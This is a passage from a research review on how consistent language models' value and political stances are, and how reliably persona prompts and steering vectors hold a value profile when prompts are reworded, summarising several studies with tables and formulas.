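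The chat model's consistency varied widely by topic. Its inconsistency score was about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, compared with about 0.2 and 0.1 for the base model. People showed a similar contrast between the two topics. Part of this contrast comes from the questions. All four questions about women's rights, such as whether women should receive equal pay for equal work, invite a "yes" that counts as support. The five questions about euthanasia ask whether it is acceptable and should be legal, but also whether people could misuse it and whether legalization could lead to involuntary euthanasia. Someone who supports legalization with safeguards can sensibly answer yes to all five, but two of those answers would count as opposition.

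A model that said yes to everything would produce the same contrast, with a perfect score on women's rights and nearly the worst possible score on euthanasia. But yes-saying can't be the whole explanation, because the questions on income inequality and sex education also mix the two directions, and those topics were among the most consistent.

The same problem affects the finding that models are steadier on uncontroversial topics, such as Thanksgiving. "Yes" meant support in 94% of the uncontroversial English questions about the US, but in only 65% of the controversial ones, so a model that tends to say "yes" will look more consistent on uncontroversial topics. Llama 3 was more than twice as topic-consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. But models were also steadier on uncontroversial questions under rewording, which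 doesn't change whether "yes" means support, so the difference is not just an artefact.

Average consistency across all topics is therefore a poor baseline for testing steering. If a steered Llama 3 gave inconsistent answers about euthanasia, it would be behaving much as it does by default. Inconsistent answers about women's rights would be a more likely sign that steering had made the model less consistent.

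### Steering with a single word

In the Schwartz steering test by Moore and colleagues, each questionnaire item describes a person and asks whether that person is like the respondent. One item, which expresses self-direction, describes a woman who likes new ideas and does things "in her own original way". The researchers added an instruction to answer according to a named value, then ranked the relevant name against 11 others by how much it influenced the answer. A rank of 11 meant the relevant name had the largest effect, and 0 meant every other name had a larger one. If the names had random effects, the relevant one would rank in the middle on average. Instead, the unrelated names had more influence, and Moore and colleagues concluded that the models were not steerable to these values.

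A model could fail this test while following the instructions perfectly. Suppose its default probability of saying that the creative woman is "like me" is 0.90. The name "self-direction" can raise this by at most 0.10. The name "conformity", which stands opposite self-direction in Schwartz's circle, might lower it to 0.40. The model would then choose "not like me", whose probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.60. The test counts this as an influence of 0.50 for a supposedly unrelated name, although the theory predicts this change. A fairer version would leave out opposing values, or check whether each name moves the answer in the right direction.

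The prompt's instructions can also conflict, because the respondent must rate how much the person is like them and then answer according to a value they may not hold. A fuller profile would resolve this by describing the respondent first. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the models may encode values in a way their test did not measure.

### Steady answers and mixed platforms

*Beyond prompt brittleness* took its 239 policy statements from voting-advice websites in Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Switzerland, which help voters find the party closest to their views. The researchers translated the statements into English. They drew 30 answers to each prompt to separate a real leaning from chance. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a clear leaning on more than 80% of the statements, while Mistral 7B and Flan-T5 did on about 40%.

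The next table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, for a sample of 50 statements. Kappa should be close to 1 for paraphrases. Negated and opposite statements should reverse the answer, so a more negative kappa is better for them.

| | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 0.66 | −0.27 | −0.33 |
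| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| Six students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |

Reliability generally rises with model size, most clearly within the Llama 2 family. The largest Llama model matched the students on paraphrases but not on reversed statements, where even its scores were about half as strong as theirs. The students also had some trouble with reversed statements, so perfect reversal would be too strict a standard.

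On the statements that passed every test, the models' answers agreed more often with left-wing parties than with centrist or right-wing ones. Answers from the medium-sized and large models favoured a bigger welfare state, a liberal society and, to varying degrees, environmental protection. But answers from Llama 2 13B and the two larger models also favoured law-and-order policies, which voters usually associate with the right. Most models' answers showed no clear stance on migration. The study interprets this mixture as a sign that the models lack a consistent political worldview, and it advises caution in calling a model left-wing.

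The advice is sound, but a mixed platform can still be coherent. A voter may see protecting people from poverty and protecting them from crime as the same duty of the state. Parties bundle issues for historical and electoral reasons, and a voter or a model can hold some of a party's positions without the others. The models' support for a larger welfare state fits less easily with their moderate support for restrictive financial policy, because benefits cost money, but a government can do both if it cuts spending elsewhere.

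Survey data can show whether models combine opinions the way people do. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) compared models with respondents in five countries to the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. He found that a model can agree closely with people's average answers even when its answers to different questions don't relate to each other as people's do, so it can look typical on each issue but hold an unusual combination of views.

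A mixed default also affects how much steering changes a model's answers. A prompt to answer as a typical left-wing voter changes little on welfare, where the model's default is already left-wing, but may have to reverse the default on law and order. The steering effect can therefore differ greatly between two topics even if the model follows the profile equally well on both.

### Ratings, choices and free answers

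When values conflict, a model has to choose between responses it may approve of separately. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, tested whether a model's ratings of single responses predict its later choices. They used 5,144 situations from four datasets, ranging from everyday dilemmas to decisions about deploying AI. The models rated each response by itself, then chose between pairs shown in both orders. They also wrote their own answers.

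The study covered 35 configurations of open models with up to about 35 billion parameters. In 10 of them, the model's ratings of responses predicted its choices between them well enough to meet every criterion the researchers had set in advance. A typical one of these 10 chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. The figure ranged from 67% for AVIBE to 86% for Qwen3.6 27B.

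Another 7 configurations had positive effects in every dataset and passed the significance test, but missed the criterion for valid answers in at least one dataset. This does not show that they were inconsistent. The remaining 18 did not produce enough usable data for an estimate. Of these, 14 were base models, which often fail to answer in the required format. They should not be counted as inconsistent, because failing to follow the format does not show that a model lacks stable values.

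The models' free answers were harder to compare. Chetvergov and colleagues used other language models to infer which Schwartz values each answer expressed. The median correlation between value rankings was 0.73 for ratings and choices, but only 0.43 for ratings and free answers. No configuration had enough usable labels in all four datasets to confirm that its ratings and free answers shared one value profile.

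One case shows why a low correlation can be misleading. GLM-4.7-Flash gave its highest rating to advice about personal growth and a support network, but it preferred a different response in all eight direct comparisons that included that response. When the model answered freely, it suggested a divorce lawyer and a plan. Someone facing a divorce could use all three pieces of advice, so the model may have held the same values across the tasks.

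When Chetvergov and colleagues later offered each model its own free answer alongside the prewritten ones, all 17 configurations with enough data favoured their own. This shows that what a model writes is connected to what it chooses, though the model might be recognizing a familiar style rather than a value. The order of the options also shifted the choices in all 18 configurations where the researchers could test for this effect.

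### Newer models

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 political issues, including territorial disputes and the rights of minorities. They put each question in three wordings. In 42 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, or 19%, at least one wording produced the opposite stance. The number of issues affected varied widely between models:

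| Model | Issues with a changed stance, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 |
| o3-mini | 3 |
| Grok-3-mini | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 11 |

Mistral 7B, the least stable model here, is the same version that Röttger and colleagues used for their rewording test, so their results for it were a poor guide to GPT-4o or GPT-5. On the dispute over Kashmir, however, every model except GPT-4o gave at least one conflicting answer. The researchers sampled one answer per wording at a setting that increases variety, so some answers would probably have changed even without rewording.

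A rate of 19% is not unusual for language models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found that 15% to 30% of ordinary benchmark questions, which have a correct answer, received more than one answer across paraphrases. The two studies used different models and numbers of paraphrases, so their rates are only roughly comparable. Still, the similarity suggests that much of the instability on political questions comes from a general sensitivity to wording and has little to do with values.

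Alali and colleagues also gave the models arguments for the other side, reversed the questions and translated many of the questions into local languages. Only 118 of the 216 stances, or 55%, stayed the same throughout. This is a much harder test than rewording. Changing an answer is also not always a fault, since a new argument can be a good reason to do so.

The benefit of size is less certain than the Llama 2 results suggest. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared models of different sizes in the Llama, DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen families, using politicians' social media posts. Larger models took more consistent stances across prompts only in the DeepSeek family. The study suggests that the models its researchers could run themselves may have been too small to show the benefit. The ratings and choices in *STONIC* don't show a simple trend either. Qwen2.5 7B did slightly better than the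 14B version, and Granite 4.1 did worse than the older Granite 3.3 of the same size.

Newer models that reason more are not automatically more consistent. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which put European survey questions to several models, reports that the relative consistency found by Moore and colleagues does not necessarily hold for DeepSeek models or for Mistral Medium 3.5 at medium and high reasoning effort.

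The longest series of results for recent commercial models comes from *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), which used pairs of politically opposed prompts and scored whether models responded to both sides with similar sentiment and helpfulness. The average of the two scores did not improve steadily with later releases. It rose from 41% for GPT-4 to 65% for GPT-5, fell to 43% for GPT-5.2 and was 57% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 52% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 57%. These scores don't measure whether a model's own stance is consistent. A model that always supports gun control may respond more warmly to a request from that side, and would then lose points.

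## Does a steered model keep its position when the question is reworded?

Unsteered models change some answers when the wording changes, and steering adds more text that can be reworded. Suppose a prompt describes a person who puts tradition first and asks whether euthanasia is morally acceptable. A tester can reword the question, the instruction around it (such as "choose one of these answers") or the description of the person. A model might keep its position after one of these changes but not after another.

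Three detailed studies of steered models kept the questions the same and varied other text:

| Study | Steering method | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Persona prompt | The instruction around the question, and whether the prompt calls the persona "you" or "the respondent" | The question and the persona's attributes |
| Tan and colleagues | Steering vector | An added instruction for or against the target behaviour | The question |
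| Braun | Steering vector | The prompts used to build the vector | The prompts used to test it |

Their results are therefore not directly comparable with those for default answers, where Moore and colleagues reworded the questions and Röttger and colleagues reworded the request for an opinion. Zhou and colleagues cite *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* by Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) as evidence that models are sensitive to the wording and format of persona prompts.

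### Measuring a persona effect

The persona effect is the difference in log odds that Zhou and colleagues measure between two personas, $P_1$ and $P_2$, that differ in one attribute. For a question $q$ with two options, A and B, it is

$$d = z(q, P_1) - z(q, P_2), \qquad z(q, P) = \ln \frac{p(A \mid q, P)}{p(B \mid q, P)}$$

One of their questions is whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Suppose a model agrees with probability 0.60 when the persona is religious and 0.40 when it isn't. The log odds are 0.41 and −0.41, and the persona effect is the difference between them, 0.81 (calculated before rounding the log odds).

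The researchers measured 57 attributes in 12 categories, using 287 short statements such as "You accept moderate risk." Only five are in the category of core values and beliefs: ethical priority, interpersonal value, worldview, religious belief and life priority. Many of the others, such as sleep quality and meal habits, have little to do with values. Each category has equal weight in the scores, so core values make up a twelfth of the result. The study is therefore better evidence about persona prompts in general than about value profiles.

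The study uses seven pairs of models from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Tülu families. Each pair consists of a base model and the same model after further training. A gain is the factor by which this training multiplied a persona effect. If the effect in the example rises from 0.81 to 1.62, the gain is 2, and the two personas now agree with probabilities of about 0.69 and 0.31.

Training doesn't strengthen every persona effect equally. The questions cover three tasks (opinions, decisions and judgments of other people's behaviour), giving 171 combinations of attribute and task. In OLMo-3, the first stage of training strengthened the effect in 157 of these combinations but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. The researchers therefore compared two descriptions of training, one with a single gain for all combinations and one with a separate gain for each.

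A description with 171 gains will always fit the data it was built from at least as well as one with a single gain. To make the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues estimated the gains on 181 questions and scored the predictions on 45 new ones:

$$Q^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\text{actual effect} - \text{predicted effect})^2}{\sum (\text{actual effect})^2}$$

The sums are weighted so that tasks and categories count equally. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting that personas have no effect scores 0. The researchers call a difference of 0.01 a point.

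### Reusing old gains or fitting new ones

Suppose a researcher has measured the gains with one prompt and then changes the prompt. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the old gains were still useful. They compared four ways of predicting the trained model's persona effects under the new prompt, all of which start from the base model's effects $x$ under that prompt:

| Method | Prediction | What it estimates from the new prompt |
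|---|---|---|
| Shared scaling | $g\,x$ | One gain for everything |
| One-amplitude reuse | $\beta\, g_{\text{old}}\, x$ | One number that scales all the old gains |
| Flexible reuse | $(u + v\, g_{\text{old}})\, x$ | Two numbers, for the average gain and the differences between gains |
| Refitting | $g_{\text{new}}\, x$ | A new gain for each attribute and task |

Reuse should beat shared scaling if the old differences between attributes still hold. If refitting beats reuse, some of those differences have changed.

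The original prompt addressed the persona as "you" and asked which option "you" would choose. The reworded prompt described a respondent in the third person and asked for the respondent's selection. Both prompts included four worked examples of the answer format, and in a separate test the researchers replaced only these examples. They left OLMo-2 out of these tests, which left six pairs. The table gives differences in points.

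| Model | Refitting minus reuse, new wording | Refitting minus reuse, new examples | Reuse minus shared scaling, new wording | Reuse minus shared scaling, new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 3.6 | 0.8 | −2.2 | 0.8 |
| OLMo-3 | 3.9 | 1.4 | −1.5 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2.6 | 0.9 | −1.4 | 2.1 |
| Tülu | 3.3 | 0.9 | −1.2 | 1.5 |

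After the rewording, refitting beat one-amplitude reuse in all six pairs, and each difference was statistically significant. In every pair except Qwen3, the old gains predicted worse than a single gain shared across attributes. When only the examples changed, refitting had a smaller lead, which was significant only in OLMo-3, and the old gains beat the shared gain in every pair. The results for Qwen2.5 are the least certain because its trained version sometimes gave very little probability to either answer letter.

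Flexible reuse is harder to beat because it can give less weight to old differences that no longer help. Refitting still did better in all six pairs after rewording, but its advantage was significant only in OLMo-3, Tülu and Llama-3.1.

Changing the persona's country caused a smaller loss than rewording did. In a separate test of 16 psychological, value and emotion attributes, the researchers placed the persona in the United States, Argentina, Germany, Australia or India, always in English. Depending on the model, reusing gains from another country produced 86% to 96% of the improvement over shared scaling that refitting did. This test provides more evidence about values than the main one, although it still mixes them with traits such as empathy.

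The change of perspective in the reworded prompt probably doesn't explain the result. A model could reasonably treat answering as a person differently from predicting what that person would answer. But Zhou and colleagues tested OLMo-3 and Tülu with six prompts, some of each kind, and gains carried over no better between prompts of the same kind than between prompts of different kinds.

Another test used a new questionnaire-style prompt, which was finalized before any model was run on it. Refitting again worked better than reusing one amplitude in OLMo-3 and Tülu, the two pairs in the planned test. It also worked better in later tests on Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, but the result for Qwen3.5 was inconclusive.

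### How much of the effect survives

These differences are small. When separate gains improved predictions for OLMo-3 by 3.1 points in the test without rewording, the typical error fell by only about 4%, from 1.054 to 1.010 in log odds. The similar lead of 3.9 points after rewording shows that the pattern of gains changed, but most of a persona effect could still survive the rewording.

Another test in the study addresses the question more directly because it leaves out the base models. Zhou and colleagues measured persona effects in each trained model with the original prompt and used them, unchanged, to predict the effects with the new prompt. They then repeated the prediction, allowing one multiplier for all the effects. The table shows the $Q^2$ scores.

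| Model | New wording, unchanged | New wording, rescaled | New examples, unchanged | New examples, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| OLMo-3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Tülu | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Persona effects clearly carry over to a new wording, but with sizable errors. The score uses squared errors, so at 0.7 the typical error is still 55% of the typical effect ($\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$), and at 0.8 it is 45%. Qwen3 has by far the lowest score, 0.28, but scaling all its persona effects by a single multiplier raises the score to 0.81. So rewording mainly changed how strongly Qwen3 responded to personas in general, while the relative strength of the effects stayed much the same.

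Changing the examples in the prompt disturbed the effects nearly as much as changing the wording did. After rescaling, the scores for the two changes differ by at most 8 points, and in Qwen3 and Tülu they are almost equal. The examples were meant to show the answer format, so much of the instability seems to come from changing the prompt at all. Swapping the order of the two options had a similar but smaller effect. A study that changes only the persona's wording should therefore include a control that changes something irrelevant, or it will overstate the effect of the wording.

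Refitting raised the scores for new wording to between 0.75 and 0.84, which still left a typical error of 40% to 50%. A gain applies to every question in a task, so it cannot capture a change that affects only some of them.

### Why similar gains predicted badly

In a comparison where both the wording and the examples had changed, the old and new gains correlated almost perfectly, but the correlation was weaker after the researchers subtracted the average gain from each set.

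Zhou and colleagues use two attributes to show how such similar gains can predict badly. Suppose the old gains are 1.1 and 0.9, and the new ones are 0.9 and 1.1. The attribute that training had strengthened more is now the one it strengthened less, so the old differences are exactly wrong. But all four numbers are close to 1, and the correlation without subtracting the average is

$$\frac{1.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 1.1}{\sqrt{1.1^2 + 0.9^2}\,\sqrt{0.9^2 + 1.1^2}} = \frac{1.98}{2.02} \approx 0.98$$

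If both base effects are 1, shared scaling predicts 1 for each attribute, with an average squared error of 0.01. One-amplitude reuse multiplies the old gains by 0.98 and predicts 1.08 and 0.88, with an average squared error of about 0.04. A researcher who saw only the correlation of 0.98 would have chosen one-amplitude reuse, even though its error is about four times as large.

The correlations without the average are more informative but still don't show whether the old gains are useful. They were among the lowest for Qwen3.5, at 0.20 and 0.27 for the two original prompts, and among the highest for Qwen3, at 0.50 and 0.63. This fits Qwen3's better results with reuse, but Zhou and colleagues set no threshold above which reuse is safe.

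### Persona effects and flipped answers

Rewording a question can flip a persona's answer without changing the persona effect. For example, if a new wording lowers the log odds of agreement by 0.6 for both of the personas discussed earlier, their probabilities of agreeing fall from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.45 and 0.27. The difference in log odds is still 0.81, but the religious persona now disagrees. Zhou and colleagues' test doesn't penalize these shifts because it compares personas under the same wording.

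The reverse can also happen, since a persona effect can shrink a great deal before either answer flips.

The study therefore shows whether a measured difference between personas holds when the prompt changes, which matters most to researchers who compare simulated groups. It doesn't show how often a steered model changes its position. A user who has asked an assistant to put tradition first cares about the answer itself, and a shift that affects all personas equally can still make that answer wrong.

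A stable persona effect can also be wrong. On American survey questions, the models correctly predicted the direction of the difference between two groups only 57% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two halves of the human sample agreed on the direction 95% of the time.

A value that works well as a one-line instruction could also have little influence in a long persona description. When Zhou and colleagues put a single trait into a full profile of a person, its effect in the base models was only 2% to 10% of its effect in a short prompt. The trait's position in the prompt or the length of the text may explain part of this, and effects this small are sensitive to rounding in the computation.

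All of these results come from small open models choosing between two options in English. Zhou and colleagues measured the probability of the answer's first token, which can favor a different option from the one the model would give in its full written answer.

### Steering vectors under changed instructions

Activation steering applies the value profile outside the prompt, so rewording the prompt doesn't change the profile. But the effect of a steering vector still depends on the text it is applied to. Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that the size of the effect varied widely between questions on the same subject, and that steering sometimes pushed answers in the opposite direction from the one intended.

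They also tested whether a vector built with one prompt worked with another. For the questions about political liberalism, they added either "You are politically liberal" or "You are not politically liberal", placing the sentence in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions, or before the user's question.

Vectors that worked well under the original prompt tended to work well under the changed ones. Across the sets of questions, the rank correlation between a vector's effect under the original prompt and its effect under the changed ones was 0.89 for Llama-2-7b-Chat and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. But the vectors were weaker on average under the changed prompts, especially in Qwen, and a rank correlation does not measure an overall loss of strength.

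This is a harder test than rewording. "You are not politically liberal" contradicts a vector that steers toward liberalism, so a weaker effect may mean only that the model responded to both signals. The test matters most to developers who steer a model with a vector and then let users write their own instructions.

Steering vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly, although the relationship was weak. A true paraphrase should change the model's default answers less than a contrary instruction does, so vectors would probably transfer better across paraphrases, but Tan and colleagues didn't test this. They point out that weaker transfer between prompts that produce different behavior is a problem in practice, because people usually want to steer a model toward something it doesn't already do.

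Most of the behaviours in these experiments aren't values. Tan and colleagues list instructions for 39 of them, and nine are clearly political, religious or ethical positions:

- **Politics:** opposing legal abortion, opposing LGBTQ rights and being politically liberal.
- **Religion:** subscribing to Hinduism, Islam or Christianity.
- **Ethics:** subscribing to utilitarianism, average utilitarianism or deontology.

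Seeking power or wealth comes close to the value that Schwartz calls power. The rest include personality traits, an interest in music and a model's awareness that it is an AI. Tan and colleagues' example of how unevenly steering can work is a preference for immediate rewards, which is not a value in this sense either. The overall rates of reversal may therefore be higher or lower than the rates for values alone.

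### What predicts a reversal

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of these reversals in the data used to build the vectors. Braun's thesis gives the full results for 36 of the same kinds of behaviour in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering moved about a third of the answers in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least.

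The steering vector $s$ is an average of differences, one per training question, between the activations for an answer that shows the target behaviour ($a_i^+$) and one that doesn't ($a_i^-$):

$$\Delta_i = a_i^+ - a_i^-, \qquad s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i$$

The steering vector is the average of the differences, so it represents them well when they point in similar directions. Otherwise they partly cancel out, and the average may resemble few of them. Braun measured how closely the differences matched the steering vector using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Steering had stronger effects and fewer reversals on behaviours whose differences were more similar to the steering vector.

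The differences for individual questions partly cancel out when they are averaged into a steering vector. For the most steerable behaviours, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average, and for the least steerable they were more than four times as long. If the differences for a behaviour all had the same length, their average cosine similarity to the steering vector would be about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least steerable. Even the best steering vectors were therefore only a rough match for the typical question.

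Reversals were also less common when the two kinds of activation were easy to tell apart. Braun projected the activations onto the line along which the vector moves them, then divided the distance between the two averages by the spread:

$$d' = \frac{|\text{mean}^+ - \text{mean}^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{var}^+ + \text{var}^-)}}$$

When $d'$ is high, the model's position on this line is a good indicator of which answer it is processing, so moving that position along the line is likely to change the answer as intended. When the two groups overlap, the same position can occur with either answer, so shifting it by a fixed amount is less reliable.

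Both measures use only the training data, so a developer could use them to spot a weak vector before applying it. But their correlations with steering success come from one older model, and Braun notes that a common cause could explain these correlations. If the model represents a behaviour along one consistent direction, the differences will point the same way, the two groups will separate and steering will work.

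Changing the training prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which combined an instruction, five examples and a filled-in answer in different ways. No kind clearly did better than the others, and each led to between 29% and 43% of answers being reversed. Some of the vectors differed greatly, with cosine similarities between kinds of prompt ranging from 0.07 to 0.86.

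Vectors built from different types of prompt tended to succeed on the same behaviours but not always on the same questions. For many pairs of prompt types, steering effects had a correlation above 0.8 across behaviours. The correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and vectors built from five examples alone were often negatively correlated with the others. Two developers using different training prompts to steer a model toward the same position could therefore get similar average results but have their vectors backfire on different questions.

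Braun concludes that unreliable steering comes mainly from how the model represents the behaviour, and less from the wording of the prompt. His experiment supports this for the prompts used to build a steering vector. He tested every vector with the same prompt format, so his results don't show whether the conclusion also holds when users reword their questions to the steered model.

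## Does a value profile carry over to related topics and other conversations?

Users ask a steered model about many things that its value profile does not cover. A profile that puts tradition first does not specify how much weight to give obedience, pleasure or independence, so the model has to determine those weights itself. It also has to keep to the profile when the conversation moves to an unrelated subject and back.

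### Setting one value and measuring the others

Schwartz's theory makes predictions about the values that a profile leaves out. Someone who puts tradition first should also care more about neighbouring values on the circle, such as conformity and security, and less about self-direction and stimulation on the opposite side. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) tested whether models follow this pattern in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* They gave six models 57 short descriptions of people, three for each of 19 values, and asked them to rate in a single session how much each person was "like you" on a scale from 1 to 6. They compared the models' answers with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups.

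They ran each of five prompts 300 times per model, at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the answers are:

- **Basic:** only the questionnaire's instructions.
- **Names:** a title and a surname.
- **Demographic:** an age, gender, occupation and hobby.
- **Generated persona:** a description of two or three sentences that the model had written itself.
- **Value anchor:** "Answer as a person that is", followed by a phrase such as "obeying all rules and laws".

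The anchor phrases came from a different questionnaire, so they did not simply repeat the items.

On average, many combinations of model and prompt ranked the values much as people do, with correlations above 0.8. But, as Libovický found with survey questions, a model can match people's averages without combining opinions the way people do. Rozen and colleagues therefore calculated how each pair of values correlated across the 300 runs. They drew a map that places strongly correlated values close together, then rotated and shifted it to match the human map, which is roughly a circle. Finally, they added up the squared distances between each value's positions on the two maps. The table gives the results at a temperature of 0.7. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

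| Model | Basic | Names | Demographic | Generated persona | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

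Value anchors gave the best or joint-best match in every model except Gemma 2 27B. The other personas were less dependable. For example, names worked almost as well as value anchors in Gemma 2 9B but poorly in Gemini Pro.

With the basic prompt, the models either hardly varied between runs or gave different answers to questions about the same value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that a model cannot be treated as an individual with a coherent set of priorities. However, the poor match on the map is weak evidence for this, because correlations between values depend on differences between respondents, and 300 runs of an unchanged prompt don't simulate 300 different people. When the runs barely differ, the apparent correlations between values are due to chance.

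To find out why value anchors worked, the researchers averaged the scores by distance from the anchor. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours scored nearly as high, and the values on the opposite side scored lowest. A sine curve fitted this pattern well in every model except Gemma 2 9B. The curve is enough to produce the human-like map. Suppose value $i$ sits at angle $\theta_i$ on the circle, has an average score of $m_i$, and receives this score when the anchor is at angle $\varphi$:

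$$s_i(\varphi) = m_i + a\cos(\theta_i - \varphi)$$

If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between two values is

$$\operatorname{corr}(s_i, s_j) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}a^2\cos(\theta_i - \theta_j)}{\tfrac{1}{2}a^2} = \cos(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

Neighbouring values then correlate at about 0.95 and opposite ones at −1. Value anchors therefore succeed partly because the experiment took them from all around the circle, which surnames and hobbies don't cover in this way. But the curve itself came from the models, since the prompt mentioned only one value.

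The correlation does not depend on the average score $m_i$, so a model can reproduce the circle while keeping many of its default priorities. People rate having power over others 1.40 points below their average for all values. In the six models with value anchors, the gap was 1.72 to 2.30 points, even though about one anchor in ten named a form of power. Steering seems to change a model's default priorities only partly.

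The questionnaire is an easy test, though, because its items nearly state the values they measure. If a model told to value tradition rates obedience highly, that doesn't show it can apply traditional values to a concrete issue such as euthanasia.

### Do steering vectors follow the same circle?

Activation steering makes it possible to look for the circle inside a model. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, built steering vectors for 20 values and checked whether those for compatible values point in similar directions. Their dataset has about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one that is neutral about it. They subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each vector and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair. For two values that are $k$ steps apart on the circle, the theory predicts a similarity of

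$$\cos(k \times 18^\circ)$$

which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites.

The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual similarities for seven steering methods, and how many percentage points each method added to the rate at which the model chose the value's answer over the neutral one. The first four methods use the difference between activations for the two kinds of answer. The last three search for a vector that makes the desired output more likely. Both models are base versions.

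| Method | Match with theory, Qwen3.5 9B | Gain, Qwen3.5 9B | Match with theory, Llama 3.1 8B | Gain, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SAS | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |
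| Unsteered activations | 0.22 | – | 0.24 | – |

Only the methods based on activation differences recover the circle, and they do so only partly. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that the output-based methods find shortcuts, because they steer the intended value about as well without reproducing its relations to other values. This fits the Qwen results, but on Llama three of the four methods that match the theory also steer the intended value far more strongly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of geometry.

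The researchers next steered toward one value and measured the change in accuracy on the other 19. With the activation-based methods, compatible values tended to gain more than opposed ones. With the output-based methods, this pattern was nearly absent on Qwen and reversed on Llama.

This does not prove that the answers form a coherent outlook. Before comparing the changes, the researchers subtracted each steering vector's average effect and each tested value's average gain. This makes it easier to see how pairs of values are related, but it hides whether accuracy on an opposed value fell. Suppose steering toward tradition raises accuracy on conformity by 6 points and on self-direction by 2. If the average gain is 4, the adjusted results are +2 and −2, so self-direction seems to have been suppressed even though accuracy on it rose.

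The comparison of directions has a similar limitation because it leaves out the part that all 20 vectors share, which is still in the vector that steers the model. People wrote most of the value-laden answers, while a language model wrote most of the neutral ones. The shared part could therefore push the model toward opinionated answers, or toward a human style, whatever value the developer chose.

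Overlapping examples may also make some vectors look more alike. Most of the dataset comes from 9,324 arguments that often carry several value labels, so one argument can help build the vectors for both tradition and conformity. When the researchers used as many single-label examples as they could, about half the total, the match for the average-difference method fell from 0.46 to 0.32 on Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 on Llama. The match for unsteered activations fell too, and the activation-based methods stayed ahead. Paraphrasing all the questions and answers barely changed the average-difference method's results.

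Even in the best match, 0.51, many pairs of values are out of place, and that score comes from a base model. The same method scored only 0.33 in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5 9B, which is closer to what users talk to. The models also only chose between two options. Braun found that a vector can have a sensible effect on average and still reverse individual answers.

### When a question has little to do with the value

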